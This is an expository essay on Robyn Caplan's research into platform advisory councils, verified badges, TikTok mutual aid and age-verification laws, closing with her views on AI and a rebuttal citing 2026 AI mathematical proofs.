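By this time many platforms had set up councils of outside advisers. Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in 2016, and Twitch and TikTok announced councils in 2020. In *Networked Governance*, a paper for a Yale law journal, Caplan (2022) looked for a term to describe them. "Self-regulation" did not fit because it refers to companies making and enforcing their own rules, and most of these advisers had no power over the rules. "Multistakeholder" did not fit either, because it describes participants such as governments, companies and charities governing together under agreed procedures, and platforms did not have to follow their councils' advice or even answer it.

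Caplan settled on network governance, a term from political science for rule-making by several organisations that depend on each other but remain independent. The idea draws on the same sociology of organisations as her earlier work on isomorphism. The members can run such a network together, leave it to one organisation, or create a separate body to run it. She concluded that platforms mostly used a form in which the company stays at the centre and its advisers have little contact with each other. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, was closer to the separate body.

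In her 2023 article, Caplan examined how companies described these relationships. She used talks by representatives of 16 companies at two conferences on content moderation, held in Santa Clara in February 2018 and in Washington that May. The companies included Facebook, Google, Yelp, Dropbox and Match.com. She searched the transcripts for discussion of partnerships, consultation and feedback, and analysed about 222 excerpts alongside company blogs and published rules.

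Company staff often spoke of their procedures as if they were democratic. Facebook's representative called a fortnightly policy meeting a "mini-legislative session". GitHub, which hosts software projects, invited users to propose changes to its policies. But Del Harvey, then Twitter's vice president for trust and safety, gave the clearest account of who decides, saying that contributors had a "voice, but not a vote". Caplan used the phrase as a heading, but Harvey was describing only Twitter, not all 16 companies. The contributors she meant included some of Twitter's own departments as well as its council and outside experts.

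Companies also consulted outsiders for practical reasons. Pinterest asked the National Eating Disorders Association for advice on a subject its staff did not know well. YouTube gave "trusted flaggers", people and organisations with a good record of finding forbidden videos, a tool for reporting many videos at once. Both arrangements gave the companies knowledge they lacked without requiring them to give up any decisions.

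Caplan worried that such arrangements could make platforms less accountable. Councils met in private, often under non-disclosure agreements, so criticism that advisers might once have made in public now stayed inside the company. Outsiders could not tell whose advice had changed a rule. Some advisers thought they had little influence. In 2019, members of Twitter's council complained in a letter that they had gone months without updates.

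The article cannot show how much influence the advisers had, and Caplan says she did not try to measure the councils' effectiveness. Company representatives at a public conference have reason to make consultation sound important. A study of influence would have to trace particular rules from first draft to final version and compare them with the advice the company received. The legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin came closer by interviewing 60 experts who had worked with platforms. According to Caplan, Dvoskin's research suggests that companies favoured advocates of stricter limits on hate speech and harassment. Those advocates may have persuaded the companies, or the companies may have listened to people who already agreed with them.

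Later events better tested another of Caplan's claims, that these arrangements depend on the company's will. Her 2022 paper had described Twitter's council as still growing. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, and on 12 December the company dissolved the council by email, telling members that it was not the best structure for getting outside advice. Neither the members who had already resigned nor those who stayed could prevent this. Caplan added the episode to her article as evidence of how easily a platform could end such a body.

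Facebook's fact-checking programme is a harder test because its partners did more than advise. Facebook set it up after Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2016 that the company did not want to be an arbiter of truth. An independent network certified the fact-checkers, and Facebook showed stories they rated false to fewer people. In January 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would end the programme in the United States and use notes written by users instead, even though the fact-checkers were independently certified and had a part in enforcement.

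Both cases support Caplan, although politics also affects what a company is willing to do. Meta made its announcement two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, and Republicans had long accused the fact-checkers of bias. The law can also take the choice away from a company. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, national regulators appoint trusted flaggers, whom platforms cannot dismiss and whose reports they must prioritize.

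## Duke since 2023: online verification, age checks and views on AI

Caplan has been a senior lecturing fellow in Duke's Initiative for Science & Society since 2023, in addition to her post at the university's Sanford School. According to the initiative, she also co-directed a Humphrey Fellowship programme in 2025 with a grant from the Institute of International Education. In Duke Science & Society's *Robyn Caplan, Ph.D*, she said she links debates from different periods to show students how little arguments about media change.

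Caplan starts one semester with the medieval problem of false messengers. Kingdoms gave messengers insignia to prove who had sent them, and impostors copied the insignia. Her students have each studied a modern system for checking identity, such as the records that sports bodies keep to catch doping. One student looked at Raya, an exclusive dating service that relies on referrals, and found people trading referrals on Reddit.

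### Platform power and mutual aid on TikTok

In 2024 Caplan, David Nieborg, Thomas Poell and José van Dijck edited a special issue of the journal *Internet Policy Review* on platform power. In *Introduction to the special issue on Locating and theorising platform power*, Nieborg, Poell and colleagues object to the habit of treating platforms as all-powerful and think power comes from unequal dependence. A very large platform can set terms that suit itself, while a new one has more reason to try to retain all its users. They also distinguish a company's control over its own service, the subject of Caplan and Gillespie's YouTube study, from its influence over politics and industry standards.

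One article in the issue examines eToro, a trading site with more than 20 million users. The site resembles a neutral exchange, but it earns more when customers take more risk, and on some products it gains when they lose. The European Union's Digital Markets Act puts special duties on a few large companies, and eToro was not among the seven that Nieborg and colleagues list. A law aimed at the largest platforms can therefore miss a serious conflict of interest at a smaller one.

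People can also use a platform's payment rules for their own purposes. In *Taking back and giving back on TikTok*, Maris, Caplan and Thach (2025) analysed 192 videos in which creators and viewers tried to direct the value they produced on TikTok towards particular people and causes. The researchers called this "algorithmic mutual aid". Viewers can contribute attention, for which the company pays, instead of pooling money or food as neighbours might in ordinary mutual aid.

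In *TikTok*, a post on the Johnson Center's philanthropy blog, Hoekstra describes how a creator with debts asks viewers to watch for ten seconds and press a few buttons. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays for views and engagement, so the creator earns money without anyone donating. One woman had made more than $1,000 towards her wedding.

The videos are good evidence of what people hoped to do and how they thought TikTok's system worked, but not of how much money reached those who needed it. The programme's entry rules in the United States also excluded most people with medical bills, because creators needed 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous month. TikTok, like YouTube, decides which creators can earn money. Another creator told Hoekstra she had left the programme because she felt TikTok was suppressing her videos.

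### How the verified badge became a mark of status

Caplan's research on the verified badge began at Data & Society. A $200,000 grant from the Internet Society Foundation, described in *Platform Mediation and The Verified Internet*, funded the work from December 2021 to May 2023. The plan was to interview 15 to 20 platform professionals involved in verification and 30 to 40 users who had tried to get a badge. In 2024, Caplan published some of the results in *A Working History of the Verified Internet*, a three-part Data & Society series.

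She traces the badge back to Friendster, a social network that required real names. By 2003 its users were making profiles for Homer Simpson, Brown University and "Pure Evil". The founder, Jonathan Abrams, deleted these "Fakesters", but new ones kept appearing. In 2004 Friendster itself carried profiles of characters from the film *Anchorman*, in a promotion with the studio DreamWorks. In the second part, written for Data & Society, Caplan sees this acceptance of fake profiles backed by a film studio as an early sign that platforms would give established institutions special treatment.

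Twitter introduced verified accounts in June 2009. The usual explanation is a lawsuit by Tony La Russa, a baseball manager whose impersonator had joked about drunken driving and the deaths of two players. In the third part of a series for Data & Society, Caplan reports that people who had worked on the badge instead traced the need for it to Oprah Winfrey, who had joined Twitter on her television show that April. Twitter wanted celebrities because they attracted a wider audience, but stars such as Kanye West were complaining about impostors, and marking the real account was easier than removing every fake.

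Both explanations may be partly right. Twitter's co-founder Biz Stone announced the badge in a blog post that also called La Russa's suit almost frivolous. Stone wrote that testing had begun before the complaint, which fits the staff's account, but the suit could still have affected when Twitter announced the badge.

The badge confirmed identity, but Twitter gave it only to well-known people and organisations at risk of impersonation. Staff arranged it through agents and managers, and some celebrities texted the founders. A badge therefore also showed that Twitter considered its holder important. Twitter's staff had to decide who was notable in countries and music scenes they knew little about. Many users believed, rightly or wrongly, that the badge led Twitter to recommend an account more often, so more of them asked for one.

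In 2016 Twitter let a wider range of users, including activists and businesses, apply for verification. Applicants had to prove their identity and show that their account was in the public interest. The company paused the programme in 2017 after people objected that it had verified Jason Kessler, an organiser of the far-right Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville. Nobody doubted that the account was Kessler's, so the objection makes sense only if people took the badge as a form of approval.

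Elon Musk began selling Twitter's verification badge for about $8 a month soon after he bought the company in 2022. Buyers could change the name on their account, and some posed as companies such as Eli Lilly and Nintendo. The badge no longer prevented impersonation, and it soon lost its prestige too. Caplan was interviewing badge holders at the time, and their reactions to losing the badge ranged from grief to indifference.

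Caplan concludes that the badge never had a stable meaning. She calls it "a kind of compromise" between an internet open to everyone and older hierarchies of fame and official position. Platforms could also use it to change those hierarchies, as when they gave badges to experts during the Covid-19 pandemic. The argument fits Twitter well. Caplan has studied badges at fifteen companies, but the series is mostly about Friendster and Twitter, so it does not yet show that badges developed the same way at the others.

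Caplan will give a fuller account in a book, *Checkmarked: The Power and Politics of Online Verification*, and announced her contract for it in September 2025. That October, University of California Press' *Recent UC Press Book Signings* (2025) listed it without a publication date, though it gave one for another title. In July 2026, the Duke Initiative for Science & Society's list of her publications still included no book.

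### Age verification laws

Platforms once verified mainly celebrities and officials, but new laws may require them to check almost everyone. Age verification means checking a user's age, for example with an identity document or face scan, before giving them access to a site. *The Future (and Past) of Child Online Safety Legislation* (Diktas, Howery and Caplan, 2025) examines American bills that require such checks or are hard to obey without them. Sofya Diktas is an engineer, and Anabel Howery was a Duke undergraduate.

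They sorted the bills into three kinds:

- **Pornography laws** require proof of age to see obscene material. Republican states have passed most of them, and Louisiana's became the model for others, including those in Texas and North Carolina.
- **Privacy laws**, mainly in Democratic states such as California and Vermont, give children's data more protection than adults' data. Companies therefore need to know which users are children.
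- **Social media laws** aim to protect young people's mental health and have support in both parties. Many require a parent's consent, so a platform may also have to check that the adult giving it is really the child's parent.

Diktas and colleagues mainly criticize most of the bills for giving little detail on how to check ages. Several states accept any "commercially reasonable" method. Utah adds only that a method may use public or private transactional data, while New York lets its attorney general issue guidance.

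Bills that specify a method for checking age usually name a government identity document. Most children have none, so in practice adults must prove that they are not children. Diktas and colleagues cite a University of Maryland estimate that nearly 29 million voting-age citizens had no current driver's licence, but that number overstates the problem because a passport also proves age. Arroyo (2026), in *To Read This, Please Upload Photo ID*, cites a later analysis from the same university, which estimated that about 21 million had no current licence and 7 million had no current government photo ID of any kind. The Maryland researchers found that young people, racial minorities and people on low incomes were more likely to lack identification.

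Diktas and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that the laws will either fail to keep children out or end anonymity online. Every bill they found that sets out commercial methods for checking age forbids companies to keep the data afterwards. But they argue that to be certain who someone is, software must compare a live scan of the person with an already authenticated identity record, as airport security does with a traveller's face and passport. In their view, if companies cannot store such records, a child can use a fake ID or a parent's credit card, but letting companies store them means every user has to reveal their identity.

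Contrary to the assumption behind this argument, people can prove their age without proving who they are. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Age Verification for Online Platforms* (2026) describes methods for doing so. Facial age estimation uses a live image, without a name or a search of a face database, and the provider does not have to keep the picture. With a British bank check, users log in to their bank, which tells the site only whether they are over 18. Even a passport check can work without a permanent record, because software can compare the document with a selfie on the spot.

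Supporters of age checks rely on this kind of separation. The Institute for Family Studies' *How to Get Age Verification Right* argues that outside services can check ages without technology companies collecting information about their users. The European Commission has released a prototype app that reads a passport or national identity card and passes on only the user's age category.

These systems can hide a user's name from the site, but whoever reads the passport still sees the name. In 2025 a hack of a company hired by Discord may have exposed up to 70,000 users' ID photos, although Discord had told users that it deleted them. According to Arroyo, users had uploaded those photos to appeal after a check misjudged their age. A law requiring companies to delete data therefore only partly addresses Diktas and colleagues' concern about privacy.

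Their legal argument has fared worse. They compared the new laws with the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which made it a crime to knowingly send indecent material to minors. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the act's indecency rules, partly because websites had no reliable way to check ages and many adults had no credit card. Diktas and colleagues thought many of today's laws would probably fail the same standard. About six weeks later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which does not require legislators to choose the least restrictive method. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) describes the Texas law as one of the most constitutionally vulnerable of its kind and counts 25 states with laws restricting minors' access to pornography.

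*Paxton* did not decide whether the social media laws are constitutional, because minors have a constitutional right to much of what appears on social media but not to pornography. Courts have blocked several of those laws. The ruling also leaves open whether age checks keep children out.

Britain's Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to use "highly effective" age checks. The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom, found that 32 services completed more than 69 million checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites checked ages, and another ten blocked British users.

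Ofcom also tracked visits to websites by children aged 8 to 14. About 8% visited a pornography site, and half of those children reached only sites with checks. Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026) calls the checks an effective deterrent and reports that 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds. But it adds that some children may have left quickly to look for a site without a check, and 47% of the pornography sites the children visited had none. The tracking began after the rules took effect, so it cannot show how much viewing fell. Older teenagers also got past some checks. In December 2025, more than one in ten 15- to 17-year-olds used popular dating apps that were supposed to exclude them.

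The British figures also bear on anonymity. On the 19 pornography services in Ofcom's sample, facial estimation accounted for 68% of completed checks, so most checks did not require a document. But most of the sites set the pass mark for facial estimation above 18 to avoid admitting 17-year-olds, so an adult who looks young may have to pass a second check, possibly with a document. Reusable digital identities, which can tell a site that someone is over 18 and nothing else, accounted for 2% of completed checks. One company dropped them after a week because users gave up partway through.

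So far, British age checks have kept some children out of some sites without making every adult give a name, so Diktas and colleagues were wrong to present total failure and the end of anonymity as the only possible outcomes. They were closer to right in complaining that American bills lacked detailed guidance. Ofcom provides this kind of guidance, listing seven methods that can be highly effective and judging them by accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has since said that New York's approach offers early lessons for others writing such rules.

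Diktas and colleagues promised a second part on the commercial methods, whether they work and the companies behind them. That part does not seem to have appeared.

Caplan has since expressed a more cautious view. In *Will AI Prompt a New Golden Era?*, a September 2025 podcast from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, she said she did not oppose verification as such, because companies can already trace most of what people do online. She wanted lawmakers to balance the harms, and she worried about the timing. Libraries were facing new restrictions, and she feared that young people from marginalised groups would find it dangerous to search for information about their identity. She also pointed to World, a project backed by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that scans people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency and could become a kind of online passport.

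### Views on AI

In the same podcast, Caplan said AI was useful in her teaching. She now assigns harder theory because students have tools to help them work through it. She was also less alarmed than many people about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio and video made with AI. She said researchers and journalists had warned of a crisis since about 2016, but deepfakes had not caused the one they expected. She did not say how she would measure such a crisis. Even if a fake video doesn't change an election, fake sexual images can do great harm to the people they depict.

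Her larger worry was that exaggerated claims for AI would weaken the professions it draws on. She cited a Microsoft study that ranked historians second among the jobs most susceptible to AI. In her view, the ranking reduced historians' work to summarising information already online, when they also conduct interviews and build archives. She added that AI "cannot produce new knowledge" and would have nothing to synthesise if people stopped producing it.

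Mathematical results from 2026 show that this claim is false. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. The same month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The models learned from human mathematics, as human mathematicians do, but they could not have found either proof by summarising what people had already written, because nobody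 had proved these conjectures before.

Her point about archives and interviews does not depend on that claim. A mathematician can derive a new theorem from known ones, but nobody can work out from published text what a Twitter employee remembers about 2009. Somebody has to ask while the employee still remembers. Caplan, for example, interviewed people who were losing their Twitter badges, and nobody could collect the same reactions today. AI might help by transcribing papers or even conducting interviews, but the work would still need people willing to talk and institutions willing to keep the records. If universities and newspapers cut that work because they think everything is already online, some of the evidence will be lost, however capable the models become.
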